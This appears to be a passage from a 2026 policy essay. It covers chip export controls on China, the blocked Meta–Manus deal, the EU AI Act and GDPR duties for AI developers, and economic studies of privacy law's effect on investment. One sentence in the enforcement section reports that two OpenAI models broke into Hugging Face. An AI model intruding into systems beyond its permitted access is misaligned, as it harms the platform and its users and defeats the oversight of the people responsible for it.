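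Horinger is limited by the supply of good chips, evidently not by power or money, and memory is the tightest part of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a 99-fold lead, hence the forecast that Huawei will produce about 1% of Nvidia's compute. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

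Huawei was already behind Nvidia before October 2022, so the controls did not cause the whole gap. But without them, China would not have to rely on Huawei. Alibaba and ByteDance could buy Nvidia's best chips like any American company, and the buildings at Horinger could hold several times as much compute.

### Do the controls slow China down?

Chinese companies behave as if chips were scarce. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware. One reason is that programs for Nvidia's chips have had many years of testing, while Epoch AI's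 *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese equivalents as unstable and poorly documented. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that leading Chinese technologists have also been cautious about China's chances of catching up.

Opponents of the controls reply that Chinese companies have learned from scarcity to do without American suppliers. Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and they now help find faults in its software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, although Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

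DeepSeek is weak evidence that export controls fail, although it is the favorite example of those who argue that they do. The company reported using 2.788 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model in 2024, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research. That was impressive engineering, but the H800 matched the H100's speed for this kind of work, and DeepSeek could buy it because the first version of the rules had a gap. The later rules would have blocked the purchase.

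Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in 2024, and Z.ai and Moonshot have moved toward publishing their best work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether American policy contributed to this trend in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They measured how often developers forked language-model software, or made their own copies to work on, in the weeks around major American policy events. Weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference, 0.131, is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks.

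Jin and colleagues call this pattern "consistent with" a response to the controls, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Chinese interest in language models was growing quickly anyway, and the Chinese government had promoted open source before the chip rules. Forks are also a weak measure of a model's quality. Still, a chip shortage gives a developer a sensible reason to publish its models. A company that lacks the chips to serve customers in Brazil can let them run the model on their own machines, which brings it users and a reputation without using its own compute. Publishing also helps a newcomer that few foreign companies would trust with their data.

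In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year but that the United States would keep its lead in compute. The prediction about compute has held up better than the one about models. Chinese developers have around a tenth of the world's chips but have stayed within months of the frontier, presumably because they learn from published methods, rent compute abroad and use their chips well. Export controls have probably reduced China's compute a great deal, but the quality of its best models rather less. It is reasonable to worry that the controls also give Huawei the market it needs to catch up in the 2030s, but Epoch AI's forecasts for this decade give that worry little support so far.

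### Manus and the price of leaving

A Chinese company could try to escape both governments' restrictions by moving to a third country, as Manus did. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when, in March 2025, it launched an AI agent that could browse the web and write reports on its own. That summer it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion.

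China's chatbot rules probably had little to do with Manus's move to Singapore. Manus relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, which were not on sale in China, and American investors were easier to reach from Singapore. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

Beijing still objected, opening a review in January 2026. It also barred the co-founders from leaving the country, according to reports cited in The Independent's *Meta’s $2bn deal to buy AI startup Manus is blocked by China* (2026). On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued a one-sentence decision that prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw, without giving reasons. Chan, Leung and Chan note in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) that the sale had seemed complete,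 since Manus's website called it part of Meta.

Meta maintained that it had complied with the law, but it gave in. In June it cut Manus off from its data while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus announced that it would delete some users' data from its months under Meta. The founders were back in charge by September, but *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) describes the ownership as unsettled, with Tencent possibly the largest shareholder.

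Singapore did not defend Manus, which had recently moved there. One of its ministers, Chee Hong Tat, said that the home country's government decides whether a technology company may relocate, as China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports. Moving to Singapore therefore gave Manus little protection while Beijing could still act against its founders, and perhaps their families and earlier companies.

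China has since put its practice into law. Rules in force since July 1, 2026 let the authorities influence cross-border movements of capital and staff on national security grounds, according to CNA's *China imposes 'national security' rules on overseas investments* (2026). In November the same review office stopped the Japanese company SoftBank from buying the Chinese part of ABB's robotics business (EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026)). *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on founders. A founder who fears being unable to sell later may stay and build in China, or may leave before the company is valuable enough for the authorities to block a sale.

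### How far the Chinese case carries

China adopted binding AI rules early and still has frontier developers, so such rules don't necessarily prevent frontier development. China's experience is much weaker evidence that another country could adopt any strict rule without hindering its developers. Most Chinese requirements concern what a public service may say and how it must label its output. A laboratory can train a model of any size without the CAC's approval, so long as it offers no service to the public in mainland China. A law that required safety tests before training, or limited the size of a training run, would restrict training itself.

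Chinese developers also have a protected home market. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Baidu and Alibaba do not lose customers there to foreign rivals that avoid the approval process. European developers have no such protection. Still, China might have been closer to the frontier without the rules. The months Baidu lost in 2023 are a small sign of that, though the chip shortage seems to be a much bigger obstacle.

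Finally, the government that writes the rules also wants the industry to succeed, and no independent court or parliament can block it when it changes its mind. It dropped the most demanding requirements in the 2023 draft within three months. But companies cannot count on this leniency. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, and the following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about 1,800 times the highest fine in the new Cybersecurity Law.

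## What European rules require and which companies they reach

AI developers have to follow two main European Union laws, the GDPR on personal data and the AI Act. Both apply to companies that serve people in the EU, so a developer in San Francisco has most of the same duties as one in Paris. The EU could not have dropped a rule within three months, as Beijing did with its 2023 draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed its latest changes to the AI Act in November 2025. They became law on July 27, 2026, six days before some of the rules they postponed would have taken effect.

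### Personal data in training

Language models learn from text that mentions millions of people. Under the GDPR, a company that collects such text is processing personal data and needs a legal basis to do so. Developers cannot ask everyone named on the web for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, they must have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh their own.

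In December 2024 the EU's data protection regulators jointly accepted that this ground can cover AI training, but left each case to the national regulator. They also warned that a regulator could order a developer to delete unlawfully collected data or even the model. Meta had paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It went ahead almost a year later, in May 2025, after making it easier for people to object. A court in Cologne refused to stop it.

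People can also ask a company what data it holds about them, have errors corrected, object to the processing or have the data erased. A company can easily delete a person's row from a customer database, but information about a person in a model is spread over billions of parameters and can't be deleted the same way. Developers can delete the stored text and filter the model's answers, but it is unsettled whether filtering is always enough.

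Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to stop processing personal data. Italy's regulator issued such an order against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks while it added privacy notices, an objection form and an age check. In January 2025 the same regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator rejected this argument because Italians were using the service.

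The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR to specify that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI training. In May 2026, Parliament was still working on the package containing this amendment, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

### What the AI Act adds for developers

The AI Act distinguishes models from the systems companies build with them, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model is among the most capable and carries "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm.

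| Model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open-weight under a free license, without systemic risk | Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training content |
| Other general-purpose models | All of the above; document the model for officials and for companies that build on it; appoint an EU representative if the developer is based elsewhere |
| Models with systemic risk, open-weight or not | All of the above; test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its servers from theft and misuse |

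At the prices used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million. The strictest duties therefore apply to models well below the frontier, including many that California's law does not cover. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and can then argue that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission must also adjust the threshold as technology changes.

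Developers can train and release a model without a license or prior approval, as long as they meet these duties. Companies that adapt someone else's model are usually exempt, because the Commission counts them as developers only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission also applies the duties to models used only inside a company if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

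Most developers meet the requirements through a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories but must convince the Commission that it fulfills them in another way.

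### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for AI models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations for the first year. Models already on the market by that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model taken off the European market, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of real enforcement") (2026).

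The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

The office has few people for this work. The new enforcement team has 38, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An incident in July added to doubts about the office's capacity. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando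 Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum can therefore rise quickly for a fast-growing company. Three percent of the $4.5 billion that Anthropic projected for 2025 is $135 million. If its revenue reached $50 billion in 2026, the maximum for the following year would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For a developer with €50 million in turnover, €15 million is 30% of a year's sales, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

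### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, mainly by delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, which employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers use. Newspapers often described the amendments as a delay of the Act as a whole.

| Rule | Originally | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as screening job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
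| AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Hidden marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | Mostly under the AI Act | Mostly under machinery law |
| Making sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban since December 2, 2026 |
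| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |

In the preamble to the amendments, EU lawmakers blame late technical standards and slow national authorities for a burden "heavier than expected". Companies would have had to meet requirements before the standards explaining how to meet them were ready. The amendments also extend some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones and simplify the registration of certain systems.

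Frontier developers gained little from the delay and came under closer supervision. The AI Office, rather than national authorities, now oversees most systems that companies build on their own models, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. It can search a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until the company complies.

### How much compliance costs

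The best-known cost estimates are also for high-risk systems. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for outside checks. Together these are 5% to 9% of the development cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated the same year that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a company with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system.

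The two estimates differ widely, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about companies' existing procedures. Setting up a quality management system from nothing can cost hundreds of thousands of euros, but many medical device makers already have one. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that worked on the Commission's study, objected that the Center had applied the costs of high-risk systems to nearly all AI spending. That criticism seems right, although the Commission's figure is probably too low for a start-up with no compliance staff.

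Neither estimate covers the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. Suppose a developer employs 50 people to meet those duties, at €300,000 each. The total of €15 million (about $17 million) would be less than 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, but more than the $14 million cost of a training run at the 10²⁵ threshold. A smaller developer would hire fewer people and could reuse others' tests, but the strictest duties would still be most expensive, relative to size, for companies just above the threshold.

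### A developer moves from Paris to San Francisco

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established" there (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The GDPR covers companies with an establishment in the EU and foreign companies that offer services to people there or monitor their behavior. A Paris developer of general-purpose models that closed its French office and moved everyone to San Francisco would therefore still be subject to both laws if it kept its European customers.

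| Rule | In Paris | In San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for its models | Apply | Apply in full |
| GDPR duties toward European users | Apply | Apply |
| GDPR duties toward people outside Europe | Apply | Mostly end |
| Representative in the EU | Not needed | Needed under both laws |
| Data protection regulator | The French one leads | Each national regulator can act alone |
| AI Act duties as an employer using AI to hire, from December 2027 | Apply | End, unless the results are used in the EU |
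| Searches of its offices by the AI Office | Possible | Not possible |
| French employment and company law | Apply | Mostly end |
| American export controls on its staff and models | Limited reach | Apply in full |

A company that moves out of the EU no longer has to follow some general business law and part of the GDPR, but it must still follow almost all of the EU's rules on its models. As a foreign developer, it must then also appoint an EU representative before it sells a model there (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The GDPR and several other EU laws have the same kind of requirement (Friedl, 2025).

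A company without any establishment in the EU is in a worse position with data protection regulators because it can face separate proceedings in every member state, whereas one with its main establishment in France deals mostly with the French regulator. OpenAI had no EU establishment in early 2023, which is why Italy could act against ChatGPT on its own.

Moving out of Europe makes enforcement harder. The AI Office cannot search a building in California, and collecting a fine from a company with no European assets could take years. But if a company has many European customers, the threat of losing access to the market would probably be enough to make it comply.

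The developer can escape the model duties only by giving up its European customers. Stopping direct sales may not be enough. If another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, the original developer remains responsible unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land. If the developer did withdraw completely, it would not have needed to leave Paris, because the AI Act would impose hardly any duties on a model that nobody offers or uses in the EU, wherever its developer is.

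### One standard, two versions or none

A foreign company that faces a European rule can apply it everywhere, make a separate European version or leave. Suppose it earns a profit *G* in Europe before compliance, and compliance costs *K*. A separate European version costs *V*, and following the European rule elsewhere costs *L* in lost sales or extra work. Its yearly gain from staying in Europe is

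$$\text{one standard: } G-K-L \qquad \text{two versions: } G-K-V$$

Leaving has a payoff of zero, so it is best only when *K* plus the smaller of *L* and *V* exceeds *G*. Otherwise, one standard is best when *L* is smaller than *V*.

Suppose a company has a *G* of €500 million and a *K* of €20 million. If a rule affects how it trains the model, a European version might need another training run, so *V* could be €150 million. Following the rule everywhere might cost another €10 million. The company then earns €470 million with one standard and €330 million with two versions. If the rule only requires a warning that puts users off, showing it only to European addresses might cost perhaps €5 million, while showing it worldwide could cost €100 million in lost sales. The company then earns €475 million with two versions and €380 million with one standard.

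The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012 and described the conditions that produce it. The market must be too large for companies to give up, and its officials must be willing and able to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as European consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to keep one standard worldwide. Apple's switch to USB-C charging on all iPhones after an EU mandate is the usual example.

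For AI, these conditions hold for only some duties. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities once and use the results in every market. But it can easily limit chatbot features, consent forms and release dates to one region, and Meta and Apple have held back some AI products from Europe. Even where developers follow one standard everywhere, the AI Act may not be the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety reports before the Act required any, and California and New York now ask for similar plans.

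Foreign governments can also weaken the effect. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. A tariff would fall on the EU rather than on the developer, so it would not change the company's calculation in the formula, but it would make European officials more cautious about strict enforcement.

### The choice between arbitrage and fragmentation

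Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply, evade the rules or leave. If they evade the rules, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend its enforcement abroad.

Gaps between governments' laws invite regulatory arbitrage. But if each government closes the gaps with its own demanding rules, regulation fragments, so companies need different products for different countries and lose the savings of building one model for the whole world. Common international rules would avoid both problems, but governments rarely agree on them when security and industrial policy are at stake. Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect "strategic fragmentation", with countries insisting on their own rules for computing infrastructure and training data while cooperating selectively elsewhere.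 They think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the near future.

The prediction dates from 2025, when there was no enforcement record to test it against. Later events fit it well for chips and access, given the American order on Fable 5 and China's treatment of Manus. They fit it less well for model safety paperwork, because most leading American developers have signed the European code and can use much of the same material for California.

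They also suggest that lighter American rules may lead companies to shift operations to the United States. The Paris example makes that less convincing for rules that apply wherever the customer is. Companies can choose their regulator more easily inside the EU, because the location of a company's main European establishment determines which data protection regulator leads. Critics had long complained that the Irish regulator was slow, but it did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. Lancieri and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that technology companies captured it and prevented GDPR enforcement. The AI Act gives companies less choice of regulator because one central office supervises all general-purpose models.

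### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain is one of several options for a developer looking for lighter rules outside the EU and the United States. It leaves AI to its existing regulators, so the financial regulator oversees AI in banking, for example. Frontier developers let the government's AI Security Institute test their models, but no AI statute requires them to. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so a developer moving from Paris to London would face similar rules on personal data.

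Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Japanese copyright law also lets developers train on protected works in most cases without asking the owners. This is one of the few rules where the location of training matters, because copying that is lawful in Japan might infringe copyright elsewhere. A developer that sells the resulting model in the EU would still need a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs under EU law.

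South Korea's AI law is the closest to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires labels on AI-generated content, safeguards for high-impact uses and risk management for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The EU's AI Act would be a much bigger concern than the domestic law for a South Korean developer that wants European customers.

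### Threats to leave and actual moves

Companies have often said that European AI rules might drive them away. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. In June 2023, more than 150 European executives warned in an open letter that the draft law could push innovative companies to move abroad. Both warnings came while lawmakers were still negotiating the text, when a threat to leave could have the most influence.

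Surveys give a slightly better idea of what ordinary start-ups intended. The German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in late 2022, and 16%, or about 18 companies, were considering either leaving the EU or giving up AI development. The figure combines two very different decisions. The start-ups were responding to a draft of the rules, their answers didn't commit them to anything, and many worked on specialized products that might have counted as high-risk. The survey is therefore evidence that some were worried, but it is a poor guide to how many would leave.

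There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters because of AI rules. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness did find that close to 30% of European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. But the AI Act did not exist then, and most of those companies more likely moved to find capital and customers.

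Headquarters moves are an incomplete measure, however, because a founder from Munich who starts a company in California never appears as a relocation, and a large company can shift a project from Zurich to Seattle without announcing it. Both choices could be responses to rules, though the Paris example suggests that the founder would gain little if the company later sold to European customers.

Mistral's founders left Google DeepMind and Meta to start the company in Paris in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. They then lobbied for lighter obligations on general-purpose models.

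## What studies of European privacy law found about investment and AI research

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect on investment. Economists have had longer to study the GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began enforcing in May 2018. They have compared European companies with foreign ones before and after those dates. Their studies are the best available test of whether a strict digital law holds companies back, but they apply only partly to frontier AI because they mostly cover small businesses in the years before ChatGPT.

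### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Venture investment rises and falls for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison would mix the law's effect with the effects of other changes in Europe. Most of the studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Europe with the change somewhere the law does not apply.

Suppose investors make 100 deals a month in Europe before the law and 95 after it, while deals in the United States rise from 200 to 240, or by 20%. If European deals would have grown at the same rate without the law, there would have been 120 of them. The estimated effect is

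$$\frac{95}{120} - 1 \approx -21\%$$

Europe has only five fewer deals than before. The other 20 count as lost only if Europe would have kept pace with America without the privacy law. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether deals in the two places followed similar trends before the law, but nobody can observe what Europe would have done without it.

### American investors and European start-ups

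In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used data on 97,717 venture deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare 24 European countries, including Britain, with the American states. After GDPR enforcement began, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to the American states, and the money invested fell by 13.2%.

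These figures compare European deals led by American investors with American deals led by European investors. When Jia and colleagues looked only at European and American deals without any European investors, European ventures still lost about 19%. The table converts the study's estimates for different kinds of deals into percentages.

| Fall in the number of European deals | Led by American investors | Led by European investors |
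|---|---|---|
| All ventures | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| Data-related ventures | 24.8% | 14.0% |
| Other ventures | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Ventures that had never raised money before | 23.4% | 14.1% |
| Repeat investments by an earlier lead investor | 16.1% | 9.3% |

This is roughly what one would expect if the law was responsible. Data-related ventures had more to lose, and American investors probably found it harder to predict how a French or German regulator would behave. Investors who already knew a company pulled back less. Some American investors also stayed in Europe as junior partners to European lead investors.

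The effect weakened over time. American investors' deals were down by as much as 26% in the first ten months, but by only about 15% at the end of 2019. The data end there, so they don't show whether the rest of the effect disappeared.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) have since revised the paper under the same title. They now use a triple difference, which also compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that do not. If, for example, European deals fell by 21% relative to American deals in the first group and by 10% in the second, only the additional fall, about 12%, would count as the law's effect. This excludes the influence of anything that helped all American start-ups equally.

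The revised estimate is a 19.2% relative fall in financing rounds that had American investors and no European ones. It measures the additional loss in data-heavy industries and covers a narrower type of deal, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier estimate of 20.6%. It is stronger evidence that the law mattered, because a general American boom can no longer explain the result.

### The 26% that people quote

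The best-known figure comes from an earlier study that covered investors from all countries. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, summarize it as a 26.1% fall in monthly European deals relative to American ones, and they found a similar fall relative to the rest of the world. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the loss was about 31% for data-related ventures and that the data ended in April 2019, less than a year after GDPR enforcement began.

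The 26% fall reported in ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) was in the number of deals, not the amount of money, and the study could measure only a short-run effect. ITIF, an American technology think tank, presents it as a lasting fall in investment, but the later paper found that American investors partly returned, so the 26% may no longer hold.

The estimated losses were also small compared with the transatlantic gap in start-up funding. ITIF puts that gap at $1.21 trillion from 2015 to 2024, or about $121 billion a year. Jia and colleagues estimate that the GDPR cost Europe $1.6 billion a year in deals with American participants, and the same calculation for purely European deals adds about $0.8 billion. Together these losses equal 2% of the annual gap. Many deals in the data have no recorded amount, so the true loss was probably larger, but it would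 have to be many times larger to explain the gap.

The estimates of money invested are less reliable than those of the number of deals, so the count is the better single measure. In an early draft of the transatlantic paper, the average size of a foreign investor's European deal fell by 42%. In the 2025 version, money fell less than the number of deals, which implies that the average American-led deal grew by about 9%. The two results may be compatible, because the definitions changed between versions and a few very large deals can affect the total much more than they affect the size of a typical deal.

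### Other explanations for the gap

American venture capital was growing for reasons unrelated to European privacy law. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows American investors making about 200 deals a month in American ventures in 2014 and about 350 after the GDPR. In January 2018, a few months before enforcement began, the United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which made profitable American companies more valuable. In a difference-in-differences comparison of Europe with the United States, such a change can easily look like harm in Europe.

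Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave a similar result, which makes a purely American cause less likely, and the triple difference removes the effect of any boom that reached all industries. But if American investors became especially keen on data companies in 2018, the triple difference would still attribute some of the resulting gap in investment to the GDPR. In the 2025 version, data-related ventures made up 49% of the American deals and 34% of the European ones.

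The law also affected American companies, because many of them have European customers. If they lost investment too, comparing Europe with America understates Europe's loss. If investment moved from Europe to America, the comparison overstates it. For example, if each had 100 deals and five moved from Europe to America, Europe would lose five deals but the difference between the two would grow by ten.

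Diversion also gives governments a reason to compete for investors. Jia, Jin and Wagman describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each country can attract them with loose data rules, even if everyone would be better off with strict ones.

Investment deals are also only a rough measure of innovation. Investors may have dropped weak companies first, and the law created some new demand. IAPP's *Academic report* notes that investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security rose by 50% after the GDPR. But Silicon Continent, an economics newsletter, cites research finding that about a third of available apps left Google's app store because of the GDPR, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The remaining apps collected somewhat less personal data, which was one of the law's aims.

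### Less data at a modest cost

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud provider to compare what about 16,000 European companies and about 16,000 American ones of similar size and industry did with their data. To keep the groups separate, they left out any company that used data centers on both sides of the Atlantic.

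In the first year after enforcement of the privacy law began, European companies stored 13% less data than they would have if they had followed the American trend. In the second year, they stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation. The storage gap could reflect slower growth rather than deletion. Switching providers does not explain the differences, because the results were similar for companies that used only the provider studied.

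The law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, so the 26% drop in storage is partly a sign that it worked. To estimate the economic cost, Demirer and colleagues modeled how companies combine data with computation. They found that the two are hard to substitute for each other and that companies behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive. But data is a small share of most companies' costs, so total variable costs rose by only 0.6% in software, and by less in services and manufacturing.

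For a software start-up with €5 million in variable costs, 0.6% is about €31,000 a year. This estimate excludes fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer, which burden small companies most, and any losses from products the company abandoned. It is therefore consistent with the much larger drop in profits at small technology companies in the 61-country study.

Data costs rose less for larger companies and for those that used a lot of computation relative to data. Frontier developers are extreme cases of both. But this study would have excluded nearly all of them because they work across borders, and it measured ordinary cloud computing rather than the use of AI chips.

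### AI patents in 48 countries

Evidence about AI research is weaker. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, counted AI patents from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. After 2011, EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than they would have if they had kept pace with countries with looser privacy laws.

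The 2011 starting date is a problem. Yoon and colleagues chose it because EU officials then began to revive plans for a new privacy law, and they argue that inventors respond to announcements. But the Commission did not publish a draft until January 2012, and nobody had to follow the law until 2018. The researchers report that the result also holds with 2016 or 2018 as the starting year, which makes the choice of 2011 less important. However, a gap that widened steadily throughout the decade for some other reason would also appear with any of these dates.

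The rise of modern neural networks is an obvious candidate for such a reason. They began to outperform older methods in 2012, and American companies with plenty of data and computing power quickly hired the people who knew how to build them. The patents also all come from the US patent office, where American inventors are most likely to file. Yoon and colleagues got consistent results when they left out the countries with the most patents, and when they counted AI publications or companies instead. Those checks help, but they cannot fully separate the effect of privacy law from other changes around 2011.

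The study also divides countries by national culture, using scores originally based on surveys of IBM employees around 1970. The estimated loss was larger in countries whose people dislike uncertainty. Among countries with little deference to authority, EU members gained relative to the comparison group. These results could reflect cultural attitudes toward privacy rules or other differences between countries such as Denmark and Romania.

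Some of the percentages are also wrong. The paper describes one group of countries as producing 103% fewer patents, which is impossible. The statistical model works in logarithms, so the coefficient of −1.029 means

$$e^{-1.029} - 1 \approx -64\%$$

The same correction changes the main result only from 10.8% to 10.2%. A larger concern is that patents may be a poor measure of progress at the frontier, where companies keep many methods secret and don't need a patent to build a leading model. Yoon and colleagues also cite other work in which companies responded to the GDPR with more research and patents.

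### From small start-ups to frontier developers

Half of the European deals in the 2025 venture study were worth less than $950,000. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, roughly 150 times as much. An investor funding a frontier developer has to worry much more about chips, staff and competitors than one deciding whether to put $1 million into a shopping app after the GDPR.

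Silicon Continent, whose author is a former member of the European Parliament, makes a more direct argument that the GDPR hurts AI, based on two of the law's principles. Companies may use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for, and may keep only what that purpose requires. But someone training a general-purpose model wants as much data as possible and does not know in advance everything the model will do. Mario Draghi's report also said that limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble large European training sets.

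This is a reasonable objection to the law, but it doesn't explain well why developers are based where they are. The same principles apply to OpenAI and Meta when they process Europeans' data, and Meta had to postpone its training on European posts for almost a year. The GDPR can delay a model or make it worse at European languages wherever the developer is based. It disadvantages a Paris developer in particular mainly when most of that developer's data comes from Europe and an American rival can use data from users at home.

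The 23% drop in American-led deals for new ventures may matter more for companies that never got started. Europe could have lost some founders who would later have built something ambitious, along with the American investors' advice and contacts. Those founders cannot be identified from the studies. American venture funds still led Mistral's first two large rounds in 2023, five years after enforcement of the GDPR began.

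### Is it the rules or the uncertainty?

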